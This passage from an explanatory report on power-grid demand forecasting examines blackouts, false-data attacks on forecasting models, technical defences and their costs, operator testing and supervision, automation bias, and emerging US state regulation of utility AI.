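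Beyond the load shedding, FERC and NERC were concerned that the eastern grid as a whole could have become unstable if another large plant had failed. Reserves were very low, although the grid's frequency fell only to 59.936 Hz early on 24 December, well above the 59.5 Hz at which most US grids begin to disconnect customers automatically.

### Blackouts with other causes

Cyberattacks can cut off power without corrupting any data. In December 2015, attackers in Ukraine caused outages by sending remote commands to open circuit breakers. They did not need to feed false data to a forecasting model or a state estimator, because they could operate the equipment directly. The case is good evidence that attackers can cause an outage by computer, but we can learn little from it about how well adversarial inputs would work.

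The attack reported on Polish energy sites in December 2025 would likewise be an example of the danger described in the forecasting experiments only if false data had led software or staff to make a wrong decision. Damage to equipment, or loss of communication with it, would be a different problem.

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 is an example of how events with similar symptoms can have different causes. It cut off all 25,638 MW of demand in Spain and all 5,900 MW in Portugal, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. The cascade took about 90 seconds, too little time for people to diagnose and stop it. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

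Like the Florida event, the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal involved oscillations. According to ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission operators, the expert panel that investigated the blackout concluded that many interacting factors combined to cause it. These included gaps in voltage and reactive power control, differences in how voltage was regulated, and generators in Spain that rapidly reduced their output or disconnected. The panel did not trace the oscillations to a single bad measurement.

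Experts from two unaffected grid operators led the 49-member panel, which included regulators as well as operators. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) gives the same main causes, which include neither a wrong demand forecast nor corrupted data. Accurate data can't prevent a voltage collapse if the available equipment doesn't control voltage well enough.

### Has machine learning caused an outage?

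The official findings do not attribute any of these outages to a machine-learning forecast or an adversarial input. But they cover too few events to rule out such causes in other outages.

A learned model could have contributed to one of these events without appearing in the findings. Neural networks were common in demand forecasting long before 2022, and some of the low forecasts during Elliott may well have come from them. FERC and NERC grouped the likely reasons for the low forecasts under weather forecasts, customers' behaviour and changes to the grid. Those categories don't separate learned models from older statistical ones, so they can't show which did worse.

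Investigators could learn more from backcasts, which rerun the forecasting model with the correct weather data. Suppose actual demand was 30,000 MW and the original forecast was 27,000 MW. If the same model forecasts 28,000 MW when given the correct temperatures, wrong weather data accounts for 1,000 MW of the error. The other 2,000 MW came from the model or from some other factor missing from its inputs.

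Even then, investigators wouldn't know whether the weather service had made a mistake or someone had tampered with its figures. They would have to compare the data the model received with the service's records. If the utility had not kept a copy of that data, a deliberate change of a few degrees could pass for an ordinary forecasting error.

Smaller events are even less likely to receive this kind of attention. The Florida oscillation did not fall into a reportable category under NERC's event analysis process, but NERC examined it in detail because it affected the entire eastern grid. If the same false reading had caused swings at only one plant, it might have remained a local repair job, like the spikes of the previous five months.

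Near misses are even harder to count. If fast-starting plants cover the shortfall caused by a false forecast, there is no outage to investigate, and the operator may record only a bad forecast and a higher fuel bill. Utilities may also have security or commercial reasons not to publish what they find.

The table compares the main events. "Automation" includes conventional controls and relays as well as software that learns from data.

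| Event | Data problem | Role of automation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, August 2003 | Wrong line status in a state estimator; missing alarms | Monitoring software failed; relays disconnected lines during the cascade | Blackout in an area with about 50 million people |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Not needed to cause the outage | Attackers used remote controls to open breakers | Local power outages |
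| Florida, January 2019 | False voltage measurement | Turbine controls repeatedly closed and reopened valves | Oscillation across the eastern grid for 18 minutes; no blackout |
| Winter Storm Elliott, December 2022 | Low demand forecasts; outdated information about plants | Scheduling relied on forecasts and plant data | More than 5,400 MW of load shedding, mainly because plants failed |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | None among the main causes | Generators disconnected as voltage control failed | Blackout across mainland Spain and Portugal |

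## Which technical defences protect forecasts, and what do they cost?

Technical defences can reduce, but not eliminate, the damage that bad data does to a demand forecast. In one experiment, repairing suspect meter readings undid about three-quarters of the harm from an attack. Some defences cause almost no loss of accuracy on good data. Their main drawbacks are false alarms and the risk of filtering out real data from a heatwave. Few researchers have tested a defence against an attacker who knows about it.

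### Trusted and duplicated sources

An operator can start by checking where its data comes from. A digital signature lets software confirm that a weather forecast came from the right service and that nobody changed it on the way. But a forecast with a valid signature can still be wrong, for example if the service's thermometer sticks or someone alters the figures before the service signs them.

A second weather service can expose such errors, but uncorrupted forecasts often disagree too. If the two services' errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 2 °C, the difference between their forecasts has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 °C. An alarm set at a difference of 3 °C would flag 29% of uncorrupted forecasts, while one set at 6 °C would flag only 3%. In the Swiss experiment, changes of at most 2.2 °C pushed average forecast errors to around 10%. The 6 °C alarm would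 miss about nine in ten of those changes.

An operator with forecasts from three weather services can use the middle value. If they forecast 34, 33 and 27 °C, the average is 31.3 °C but the middle value is 33 °C. One false source can't push the middle value outside the range of the other two. This protection depends on the sources being independent. At the Florida power plant, three devices agreed on a false reading because they all relied on one transformer. Extra weather data also costs money, which is why Britain's NESO long relied on a single supplier. None of the defence studies below tested duplicated weather data, so the case for it rests on this reasoning and on past failures.

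### Plausibility checks and anomaly detection

Plausibility checks apply fixed rules, such as rejecting a temperature outside the historical range or a meter reading that hasn't changed for hours. They are cheap and fast and catch many ordinary faults, but they do little against false values that look normal. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, lists attacks in which the false values ramp up gradually or follow a smooth curve, and warns that skilled attackers can avoid noticeable breaks from past patterns.

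Anomaly detection replaces fixed rules with a model of normal data. *Overcoming Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Power Grid Load Predictions* (Zhou, Canady and colleagues, 2020) uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings, tries to reconstruct it, and treats any reading that differs too much from its reconstruction as suspect. The researchers set each meter's alarm threshold at the largest difference in the training data, which keeps false alarms rare but leaves room for tampering. On a simulated network with 109 loads, an attacker changed the readings of 40% of the meters by up to 20% each without setting off an alarm. The forecast's mean squared error rose from 0.126 to 0.921, so its typical error nearly tripled.

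Detectors can also adapt to an anomaly and start treating it as normal. Madabhushi and Dewri (2025), in *Mitigating Over-Generalization in Anomalous Power Consumption Detection using Adversarial Training*, studied detectors that predict a household's electricity use from the previous 60 readings and raise an alarm when actual use is very different. They simulated surges in actual use from hijacked appliances, not false readings, but the detectors would face the same difficulty with both. After a few high readings, the models began to predict high use, so they missed later surges and raised alarms when use returned to normal. Two of the models did little better than guessing, catching 55% and 51% of the anomalies with false alarm rates of 48% and 44%.

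Madabhushi and Dewri then altered the last reading in 5% of the training examples but kept the correct answers, to teach the models not to follow sudden jumps. They report that this improved the simplest model's performance by 70%. But some training methods made other models worse, and some attacks still went undetected.

Shi and colleagues built a more elaborate detector for the newer forecasting models they had attacked. One of its checks hides the latest part of the data, forecasts it from the earlier part and compares the forecast with the hidden data. Six small models each examine a different kind of evidence, and a coordinating model decides whether to accept the data. They trained the system with reinforcement learning, penalising missed attacks, false alarms and delay.

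The best version had F1 scores of 0.92 to 1.00 across three datasets and two kinds of attack. In a separate comparison, it caught 96.2% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean data. An ordinary neural network given the same kinds of evidence caught 94.8% with 3.4% false alarms, so most of the performance came from the evidence rather than the more complicated training.

A false alarm rate of 2.2% is low for a test but would produce many false alarms in daily use. An operator checking one forecast every hour would get about 193 a year, and one checking ten local forecasts every hour would get about five a day.

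### Repairing suspect data

An operator still needs a forecast after discarding suspect data, so repair methods estimate plausible replacement values from the data that remains.

Zhou and colleagues' method repeatedly dropped a random share of the readings, used the autoencoder to reconstruct them, and replaced those that looked wrong. It did this at three levels of sensitivity. After each hour, it compared the resulting forecasts with actual demand and gave more weight to the level that had produced the most accurate one. This weighting needs a trustworthy measurement of total demand, such as one from a substation meter that the attacker can't alter.

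The table gives the forecast's mean squared error for one setting, in which the method dropped 5% of the readings at a time and repeated this 80 times.

| Share of meters altered | No repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.173 | 0.149 |
| 20% | 0.311 | 0.149 |
| 30% | 0.538 | 0.188 |
| 40% | 0.921 | 0.301 |
| 50% | 1.329 | 0.500 |

With 40% of the meters altered, repair removed 78% of the error that the attack added. But the result depended heavily on the settings. When the method dropped 20% of the readings at a time and repeated this 40 times, the error was 0.994, worse than with no repair. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the best protection can require too much computing for real-time use.

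Shi and colleagues built software that separates a series of readings into a slow trend and faster variations, then shrinks the faster variations. It sets the amount of shrinkage by finding a similar period in the same customer's clean records. If it can't find a close enough match, it skips the repair and uses a persistence forecast, which assumes that recent demand will continue.

They compared this method with simpler ones on data their detector had rejected, including clean data rejected by mistake. A repair counted as harmful if it raised the forecast error by more than 1%.

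| Repair method | Distortion removed | Distortion added to clean data | Harmful repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savitzky–Golay smoothing | 31.6% | 2.9% | 12.7% |
| Kalman smoothing | 35.8% | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Same shrinkage for all data | 42.6% | 2.0% | 8.1% |
| Adjusted shrinkage | 63.4% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Adjusted shrinkage, skipped without a close match | 61.8% | 0.6% | 2.1% |

Skipping doubtful repairs gave up very little benefit and cut the harmful ones by more than half.

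The repaired data was less accurate than these percentages suggest. On the two regional datasets, its relative squared error was still between 1.6 and 1.9, worse than a flat line, which scores 1. The method also leaves the slow trend largely unchanged, so it would do little to correct readings that were all 5% too low.

Detection and repair together took 8 milliseconds on average and 14.5 at most, within the 16-millisecond limit that the researchers took from a standard for substation messages. Day-ahead forecasting allows much more time, so computing delay hardly matters here. Waiting for a person to investigate an alarm could matter more, because unit commitment has a deadline.

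The system also keeps an audit record. For each set of readings, it stores an identifier, the forecasts before and after repair, and a hash, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the readings. After a bad forecast, an investigator could use the hash to check whether the model received the same data that the source sent.

Another part of the system uses a language model to look for attacks in the logs of grid devices. In a simulated month with 18 attack periods and 180 normal ones, it caught 14 attacks and raised five false alarms, while fixed rules caught 11 and raised eight. It found only two of the four attacks that gradually manipulated measurements, the type most relevant to forecasting. The model's instructions also listed the possible attacks and included examples from a similar network. A person still had to approve any action.

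### Models that resist bad data

A forecasting model can also learn to give less weight to false records. In the 2018 tests by Luo and colleagues, all the standard methods failed once the tampering became large. Song and Wang's newer regression method adds a correction to each past demand reading that doesn't fit the model. If r is the mismatch between the reading and the model, and t is a threshold, then:

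Correction = r − t² / r, if r is larger than t (otherwise zero)

With a threshold of 1,000 MW, the method doesn't change a reading that is 500 MW too high. It subtracts 1,500 MW from a reading that is 2,000 MW too high, leaving a mismatch of 500 MW. It subtracts 9,900 MW from a reading that is 10,000 MW too high, leaving a mismatch of only 100 MW. The most extreme readings therefore have little influence on the model, whereas in ordinary regression they have the most.

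The method barely reduced average accuracy on clean New England data, but a yearly average can hide a serious weakness. Demand on a record cold morning may also be 2,000 MW above the model's forecast, and the method would remove most of that difference as if it were false data. The model would then learn even less about extreme weather, and forecasts were already too low during Winter Storm Elliott.

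Adversarial training prepares a model for false data by including some in its training. *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version, which multiplied some of the inputs by random factors but kept the true demand as the correct answer. Anand and Pappas instead calculated the changes that would harm their forecaster most, trained it on those, and repeated the process.

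Retraining slightly improved accuracy on clean electricity data, but we can't tell how much it helped against attacks because Anand and Pappas don't report the original model's error on attacked electricity data. On three other datasets, covering road traffic, river flow and births, errors under attack fell by 3% to 16%, a useful but modest improvement.

One version of the alarm that accompanied the models raised four or five false alarms a month for a single customer. Another raised only two or three a year, but it allowed an attacker to cause more forecast error with the same amount of tampering.

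### Comparison with a simple forecast

An operator can compare its main forecast with a simple one that uses only past demand and the calendar. False weather data can't affect the simple forecast directly, so a large gap between the two is a warning. The operator can also use the simple forecast in place of the main one.

In Kaljevic and colleagues' New England tests, leaving out information about the next day nearly doubled Chronos-2's error when that information was exact, and more than halved the error when it was badly wrong. The operator therefore needs to leave the information out only when something is wrong with it, which brings back the problem of false alarms.

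Suppose a grid has 30,000 MW of demand, and the main forecast has a typical error of 500 MW and the simple forecast 1,000 MW. If the errors are independent, the typical gap between the forecasts is √(500² + 1,000²) ≈ 1,120 MW. An alarm set at three times that gap would rarely go off by mistake, but it would miss most shifts smaller than about 3,350 MW, or 11% of demand. An alarm set at twice the gap would detect shifts of around 7.5%, with about one false alarm a day if the operator compared the forecasts every hour. In either case, the error in a false forecast could exceed a 3% reserve before the alarm went off.

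### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows how an alarm works can look for the most harmful data that it will not flag. In the earlier model with 24 temperature inputs, an alarm that flags any change above 3 degrees still allows changes that together shift the forecast by 720 MW. The size of the shift that an attacker can still cause is a better measure of the defence than the share of known attacks it catches.

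Zografopoulos and colleagues conclude that many existing defences work mainly against attack patterns that their developers have already seen. An attacker can gradually find a way past a fixed defence by testing it repeatedly and adjusting the false data. The table shows how far each study tested for this.

| Study | Defence | Attacker in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Anand and Pappas | Retrained forecaster and alarm | Knew both |
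| Zhou and colleagues | Autoencoder and repair | Knew the forecaster and the basic detector |
| Shi and colleagues | Detector and repair | Used two fixed attack methods |
| Tang and colleagues | Training on altered data | Changed inputs the same way as in training |
| Madabhushi and Dewri | Retrained anomaly detector | Added surges without knowing the detector |
| Song and Wang | Robust regression | Changed past readings at random |

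Hoque and colleagues also included an attacker who could query the detector and adapt to its outputs, but their detector protected telemetry, not demand forecasts.

Even the stronger tests had limits. Zhou and colleagues' attacks caused almost exactly the same damage before repair in every setting, which suggests that the attacker did not adjust to the repair method. Anand and Pappas's main attack stopped as soon as its next step would set off the alarm, so a longer search might have done more harm. On their traffic data, a cruder attack that didn't use the forecasting model caused nearly four times as much error as the standard one. A defence that survives one strong attack may still fail against another.

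### What a mathematical guarantee would show

With a mathematical guarantee, the operator wouldn't have to guess which attack comes next. For example, suppose every temperature is within 2 degrees of the truth. In the model with 24 temperature inputs, each input changes the demand forecast by at most 10 MW per degree, so the forecast can't change by more than 24 × 10 × 2 = 480 MW. The operator could then hold 480 MW of reserve against any tampering within that limit.

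Such a guarantee covers only the change in the forecast. It doesn't show that the forecast was accurate to begin with, or that the false data will stay within 2 degrees. A useless model that always forecast 25,000 MW would have a perfect guarantee, because its forecast would never change.

Neural networks are harder to analyse. Anand and Pappas give an exact limit for a simplified version of their forecaster, with one layer at each end and the nonlinear parts removed. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019) found guarantees for networks that classify a grid's condition as safe or unsafe, using an optimization method that can prove a classification stays the same across a range of inputs. In the worst case, each extra neuron can double the computation needed for this kind of proof, which makes large networks difficult to verify. These guarantees also don't limit a demand forecast's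 error in megawatts.

Randomized smoothing works with larger models because it treats the model as a black box. The software runs the model many times with random noise added to the inputs and averages the forecasts. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) proved limits on how much the probabilities in a forecast can change, and *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) extended these guarantees to models that forecast several series together.

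For normally distributed noise, a standard limit is:

New probability ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + d / σ)

Here p is the original probability, σ is the size of the noise, d is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the inputs, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the smoothed model gives a 50% chance that demand will stay below 30,000 MW. If one temperature changes by 2 degrees and the noise is also 2 degrees, that chance can rise to at most 84%. But if all 24 temperatures change by 2 degrees, d is 9.8 and the limit is above 99.999%, which is almost useless to the operator. Lowering the limit to 84% would require noise of 9.8 degrees in every temperature, which would ruin the forecast.

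Guarantees exist for forecasters of realistic size, but they can be too loose to use. None of these works proves a useful limit in megawatts for a full-size demand forecaster. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* described the formal treatment of the problem as "still only at its beginning".

### Real heatwaves and false temperatures

A filter that removes surprising data can remove the warning of a real heatwave. If demand was 30,000 MW yesterday and the new forecast is 33,000 MW, a detector may reject the data behind the forecast as implausible. If the forecast was correct, a fallback that repeats yesterday's demand would be 3,000 MW too low, the same error that a successful attack could cause.

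Shi and colleagues' results show how much harder unusual conditions are for automatic repair.

| Conditions | Distortion removed | Harmful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same season as the clean records | 61.8% | 2.1% |
| Different season | 42.8% | 8.4% |
| Rare events | 29.4% | 9.7% |

During rare events, the software also fell back on the persistence forecast in almost half of cases. That forecast is likely to be least accurate when demand is changing quickly.

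An operator can decide how to treat a surprisingly high forecast by comparing the cost of each mistake. In the earlier 10,000 MW example, a forecast that was 8% too high cost about $16,500 an hour, while one 8% too low caused a shortage costing $5.24 million. With those figures, planning for the heatwave is cheaper on average if the chance that it is real exceeds 0.3%. If fast-starting plants can cover the gap, a low forecast costs only about $105,000 and the break-even chance rises to 14%. In both cases, the operator should have strong evidence of false data before rejecting the higher forecast.

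This rule lets an attacker waste money by faking heatwaves, but that is usually less harmful than a shortage. The rule doesn't help when false data hides a real heatwave, because a detector trained on past weather is unlikely to flag mild temperatures. The operator needs other evidence, such as readings from its own thermometers, data from another weather service, or metered demand that stays above the forecast.

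### Better models or more reserve?

Extra reserve protects against a forecast that is too low, whatever the cause, including attacks that nobody has tested. Its cost is easier to calculate than the benefit of a better model. In the 10,000 MW example, covering a forecast that is 8% too low requires a reserve of 8.7% instead of 3%, which is an extra 570 MW when the forecast is accurate. At the assumed $20 an hour for each megawatt, that costs $11,400 an hour, or about $100 million a year.

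If a better model halved the worst error to 4%, the operator would need only 120 MW of extra reserve, costing about $21 million a year. The saving would probably far exceed the cost of developing the model. But the operator could safely reduce its reserve only if the 4% limit held against new attacks, and the tests so far don't establish that.

Holding the larger reserve only on the 15 riskiest days of the year would cost about $4 million. An operator could choose those days using extreme weather forecasts and disagreements between sources. If the operator instead added six hours of extra reserve after each detector alarm, the 193 false alarms a year would cost about $13 million, and the operator would still be unprotected against an attack the detector missed.

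## How do grid operators test and supervise these systems?

Grid operators test forecasting models on past data and keep comparing forecasts with actual demand once a model is in use. Their staff can usually change a forecast or reject a recommendation. These methods catch many ordinary errors, but good results on ordinary days don't show how a model would respond to false data, and staff may not notice when the model goes wrong. In a NERC survey, 47% of respondents disagreed that they would know when an AI tool was giving a bad answer.

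### From past data to live use

Developers test a model on past data by hiding part of the record from it. They might train it on 2021 to 2024 and then have it forecast every day of 2025. The test is fair only if the model gets the information that operators had at the time, including weather forecasts that turned out to be wrong. In the New England tests described earlier, Chronos-2's average error was about a third lower with exact information about the next day than with moderately wrong information.

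An average can also hide failures in rare cases. PJM had this problem with its models for reading outage tickets, because very few tickets involve new equipment. If only 10 tickets in 1,000 involve new equipment, a program that labels every ticket "no new equipment" is right 99% of the time but misses all 10. Walter and colleagues report that XGBoost gave the best balance between missed cases and false alarms. In demand forecasting, the rare cases are record cold mornings and heatwaves, and errors on those days barely affect a yearly average.

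A model that passes tests on archived data can then run alongside the existing tool for a period, without its output being used to run the grid. Britain's NESO plans to do this for its Volta programme. Running on live data exposes problems that cleaned archive data doesn't, such as late weather feeds and meters that change their data format.

A short trial can easily miss the days that matter most. Suppose five mornings a year are cold enough to cause trouble. If they were equally likely to fall at any time of year, a three-month trial would miss all five about 24% of the time (0.75⁵). But cold mornings come in winter, so a trial from April to June would almost certainly miss them. Shadowing also can't show how staff will behave once they depend on the new forecast, because during the trial they still use the old one.

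### Approval and version control

Before a model goes live, someone has to decide what it may do and who is responsible for it. Walter and colleagues advise managers to state at the start how they will use the results, and to set checkpoints along the way. Operators can also limit a model's authority at this stage. With PJM's proposed load-shedding tool, for example, a person would still have to verify each plan.

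The rest of this step is a recommendation, not a description of any one operator's practice. The approval should name the specific version of the model, its training data, its settings and the software that prepares its inputs. If any of these changes, the operator needs to test the new version.

Version control helps staff find the cause when a forecast suddenly looks wrong. Suppose tomorrow's forecast peak drops from 30,000 to 28,500 MW on the day of a model update. Staff can run the old and new versions of the model on the same inputs. If the old version still gives 30,000 MW, the update caused the drop. If both give 28,500 MW, the cause is in the data, and staff should check the weather feed and the meters.

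The operator also has to control who can replace a model or edit its training records. Walter and colleagues warn that attackers can break into accounts with weak passwords and no second login step, and that an attack on an AI system can degrade its performance as well as expose data. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) notes that mandatory cybersecurity standards already require change management for some systems, which may be difficult when a model is updated often.

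### Monitoring, retraining and going back

Distribution shift can make a model less accurate over time. Walter and colleagues call this model degradation and give the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. Restrictions changed how people used electricity, and weekday peak demand in PJM's territory fell by 10.4% on average between March and May 2020. A model that relied only on the weather and the calendar would have overestimated those peaks by more than 10% on average.

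Such a large error is easy to see, but a small one takes time. Suppose a model's daily errors normally average zero and have a standard deviation of 2%. The average of n days then has a standard deviation of 2/√n %. If staff investigate when the average is three times that far from zero, an error of 10% stands out on the first day. A steady error of 1% takes about 36 days to reach the limit:

3 × 2 / √36 = 1%

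Real forecast errors tend to persist from one day to the next, so the wait would usually be longer. Staff could set a lower limit and investigate sooner, but they would get more false alarms. Walter and colleagues describe the same difficulty from PJM's side, saying it can be hard to tell when a drop in performance requires action, and when to retrain the model or switch to a backup system.

Monitoring also requires people to watch for alerts and respond to them. After a member of PJM defaulted on its obligations in a financial market for transmission costs, PJM built software to flag unusual bids and display them on dashboards for analysts. It relied on volunteers to watch the dashboards, and they were not always available. Changes in the market data then made the displays inaccurate or broke them. Staff had no set procedure for handling flagged bids, which were not necessarily harmful.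 An alarm on a demand forecast would be no more useful under those conditions.

Retraining on recent data, the obvious remedy for a degraded model, can make its errors more dangerous. Suppose demand falls from 30,000 to 27,000 MW during a lockdown. The old model forecasts 3,000 MW too much, which is expensive. If the operator retrains it on the lockdown months and demand then recovers, the new model may forecast 3,000 MW too little, which is dangerous. An operator that kept the old model could switch back to it as soon as restrictions end.

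False records are a harder problem because they can corrupt both the model and its test. Suppose the meters in an area read 5% low for months, so that 10,000 MW of demand appears as 9,500 MW. A model retrained on those readings will forecast 9,500 MW, and its measured error will be zero because the same meters are used to check it. The operator will then plan for 500 MW too little. To find the fault, staff need a separate measure of demand, such as the output of the area's power plants plus the power flowing in from outside.

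The last option is to return to a simpler method. The right moment is hard to judge under pressure, so an operator should write down the conditions for switching beforehand, for example two peak forecasts in a week that are more than 5% too low. The operator also has to keep the simpler method ready, because if nobody has run it for two years, its inputs may have stopped arriving and the staff who understood it may have left. PJM's volunteer machine-learning team had trouble replacing members who left the company.

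### NERC's advice

In its 2024 white paper, NERC recommended that operators keep the final say over AI tools, track the origin and quality of the data, and make sure staff can keep the system running if a tool fails. These recommendations are not binding.

An operator's final say is most useful when there is time to use it. A dispatcher who receives a load-shedding plan can study it before calling a utility. But MISO's staff can't check every value in a forecast, and automatic restoration can finish before anyone has read the alarm. In those cases, people can realistically only set limits on the software and decide whether to turn it off.

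Tracking where data comes from lets a dispatcher see whether two forecasts that agree are independent. PJM has set up a data governance function that assigns responsibility for data, oversees its quality and keeps company-wide records describing it. These measures help staff find the source of an error, but the record would still look correct if an attacker altered the data at its recorded source.

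Staff can take over from a failed tool only if they know it has failed. In August 2003, FirstEnergy's operators did not know that their alarm system had failed. A tool should therefore show when it last received fresh data, and some exercises should include a tool that keeps running but gives wrong answers. Turning the tool off for a drill is easier, but it tests only obvious failures.

### Can people catch a bad forecast?

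People who work with a reliable tool tend to stop checking it, a habit that psychologists call automation bias or over-reliance. The habit is understandable, because if 5 forecasts in 1,000 are dangerously wrong, an operator who accepts them all is right 99.5% of the time.

Checking forecasts more carefully can look like a mistake. Suppose 5 of 1,000 forecasts are bad, and an operator corrects three of them but also changes about 20 (2%) of the 995 good ones. Only 3 of the roughly 23 changes were needed. Colleagues may conclude that the operator should trust the model more, although those three changes could have prevented shortages.

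Over-reliance can also cause operators to lose situational awareness, which is their understanding of what the grid is doing and what will probably happen next. To work out a forecast by hand, an operator has to look at the temperature, recent demand and the time of sunset. Operators who receive a finished forecast can skip this, and then have little to compare the forecast with when it is wrong.

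The NERC survey suggests that people in the industry are aware of the problem. In it, 53% of respondents agreed that they would know when an AI tool was giving a bad answer, and 47% disagreed. If all 47 respondents answered this question, the split was 25 to 22. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the result can't show which view is more common. The question also measures respondents' confidence, and some of the 53% may overestimate their ability to spot a bad answer.

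Most evidence about what operators do in practice comes from real events, and it is mixed. Coordinators noticed the Florida oscillation fairly quickly but could not find its source. During Winter Storm Elliott, however, the margins that Santee Cooper and LG&E/KU had added made their forecasts more accurate, and no one had to identify which input was wrong.

The simulated attacks on forecasts described earlier used software in place of operators, so they don't measure how often a person would catch false data. Researchers could test this directly by putting control-room staff through simulated shifts, some with a forecasting tool and some without, and giving them a few false forecasts among many good ones. They could then measure how many false forecasts the staff caught and how long it took. With 20 operators, for example, the result would still be rough. If 12 of them caught a particular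 error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

Better training might help. Walter and colleagues want staff to be able to notice when data starts to depart from past patterns, and PJM opened an online Analytics Academy in 2023 to improve such skills. By late 2024, more than 333 employees had spent nearly 4,000 hours on it, or about 12 hours each. Those figures only measure attendance, so PJM would need to run an exercise with false data to learn whether the courses make people better at recognizing it. PJM's control centre also employs meteorologists, who are probably better able than most dispatchers to question a strange temperature.

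Explanations of a model's output are another possible aid. ERCOT writes that power-system experts hesitate to trust models whose workings they can't see, and it describes several methods for explaining them. One, called SHAP, divides a forecast among its inputs according to how much each contributed. For a simple weighted sum with independent inputs, the formula is:

Contribution = weight × (input − its average value)

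In the earlier model with 24 temperature inputs, each input has a weight of 10 MW per degree. If false data makes all 24 temperatures 5 degrees lower than average, SHAP will attribute 24 × 10 × (−5) = −1,200 MW to temperature. An operator who knows the day is hot would immediately see that the temperature data needs checking. But the explanation correctly describes how the model used the false data, so it could instead reassure an operator who has no other information about the weather.

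ERCOT also lists counterfactual explanations, which show how a different input would have changed the result. In this case, the software would report that the forecast would be 1,200 MW higher if every temperature were 5 degrees higher. The operator could then judge how much the forecast depends on the weather feed, and whether checking the feed is worth a ten-minute phone call.

Extra displays and explanations also take up operators' attention. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, set up a working group on machine learning in grid operation in early 2022. The group's brochure, completed in 2024, describes data overload and the growing mental load on operators as problems that AI could help with. AI can help only if staff spend less time supervising it than it saves them.

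### The New York audit

The New York Public Service Commission ordered an inventory of utilities' AI uses on 17 September 2026. According to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026), utilities have 60 days to file their first reports, which puts the deadline in mid-November, and must then report every six months. The commission has only begun to collect information and has no findings yet about how well utilities supervise their models, although *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) calls the order an audit.

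Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* lists the commission's concerns, including misconfiguration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", which could affect safety and reliability. Dennis DiBari of the state's Department of Public Service said a possible failure or misconfiguration of AI in critical infrastructure was a new category of risk for the commission to consider. These are reasons for opening an inquiry, and they don't show that any New York utility has had such a failure.

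The method relies on what utilities report about themselves. The commission will compare their policies and procedures with commonly accepted governance frameworks. Its definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover an ordinary demand forecast, because it includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments.

A complete list would be useful, because regulators can't supervise systems they don't know about. But a utility with an excellent written policy can still have a model that fails when one weather feed goes stale, so the commission would learn more if it also asked for test results. Its order applies to utilities, while a separate organization, NYISO, runs New York's transmission grid and forecasts statewide demand. The reports may therefore include little about the forecasts that matter most for scheduling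 power plants.

Officials in other states are asking similar questions. In March, the Arizona Corporation Commission announced a docket on AI in plants and distribution systems (*Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry*, 2026). Mondaq reports that Arizona then asked utilities how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning. In October, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned their state's regulator for a review that would include the level of human oversight of each system (WSHU, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, 2026).

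### What would a convincing test contain?

The forecast results that operators publish, such as those in PJM's monthly reports, mostly concern accuracy and can't show what the model would have done with a false temperature. Walter and colleagues list data poisoning among the risks of AI, so PJM is aware of the danger. Outsiders can't easily tell how many operators test for it, partly because operators have good reason to keep the results from attackers.

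A test based only on average accuracy can favour the wrong model. Suppose the operator of a grid with 30,000 MW of demand is choosing between two models. Model A has an average error of 1.5% (450 MW) and model B has one of 1.7% (510 MW), so an operator that saw only the averages would probably choose A. When every temperature input is 3 degrees too low, however, A's forecast is 2,400 MW too low and B's is 900 MW too low. If the operator has 1,500 MW of reserve and fast-starting plants, it can cover B's error but would be 900 MW short with A.

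A convincing test file for a forecasting model would include at least the following.

| Test | Results to record |
|---|---|
| Past days, with the weather forecasts issued at the time | Errors in megawatts, with high and low forecasts separate, by season and hour |
| Extreme weather and holidays | The same errors, and the number of days tested |
| Missing, stuck and day-old inputs | Change in the forecast, and whether an alarm went off |
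| All temperatures wrong in the same direction | Change in the forecast for each degree of error |
| Harmful inputs designed with knowledge of the alarms | Largest undetected change in the forecast |
| False records in the training data | Errors on good data after retraining |
| Day-ahead plans based on the bad forecasts | Any shortage left after using reserve and fast-starting plants |
| Switch to the backup method | Time taken, and the backup's own errors |
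| Simulated shifts with control-room staff | Bad forecasts caught, good forecasts changed, and time taken |

The number of extreme days matters because a forecast can do well on a few of them by chance. Most of the operators studied after Winter Storm Elliott had used three years of data. If five days a year are extreme, that gives 15 cases. Even if the forecast was adequate on all 15, its true failure rate on such days could still be as high as 18% (at 95% confidence, treating the days as independent).

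Operators can create harder tests by adding older storms or by raising or lowering the temperatures in recent records. Older records describe a grid with fewer heat pumps and solar panels, and altered records depend on assumptions about how customers would behave. Operators should therefore record these results separately from those for recent, real days.

People who did not build the model should run the tests, since developers tend to check for the failures they already had in mind. The operator can automate most of the tests and repeat them whenever it retrains the model. Exercises with staff take longer, but an annual one would also give them practice with a failure they may otherwise first face during a storm.

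## What do laws and standards require?

Grid operators in North America must have procedures for spotting bad real-time data, but no NERC standard specifies how to test a machine-learning demand forecast. From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will impose duties on data poisoning and adversarial inputs, but only for high-risk systems, and a day-ahead demand forecast probably isn't one. Most of the detailed advice on AI in power grids is voluntary, so a utility that buys its forecast from another company has to get much of its protection through the contract.

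### Real-time data in North America

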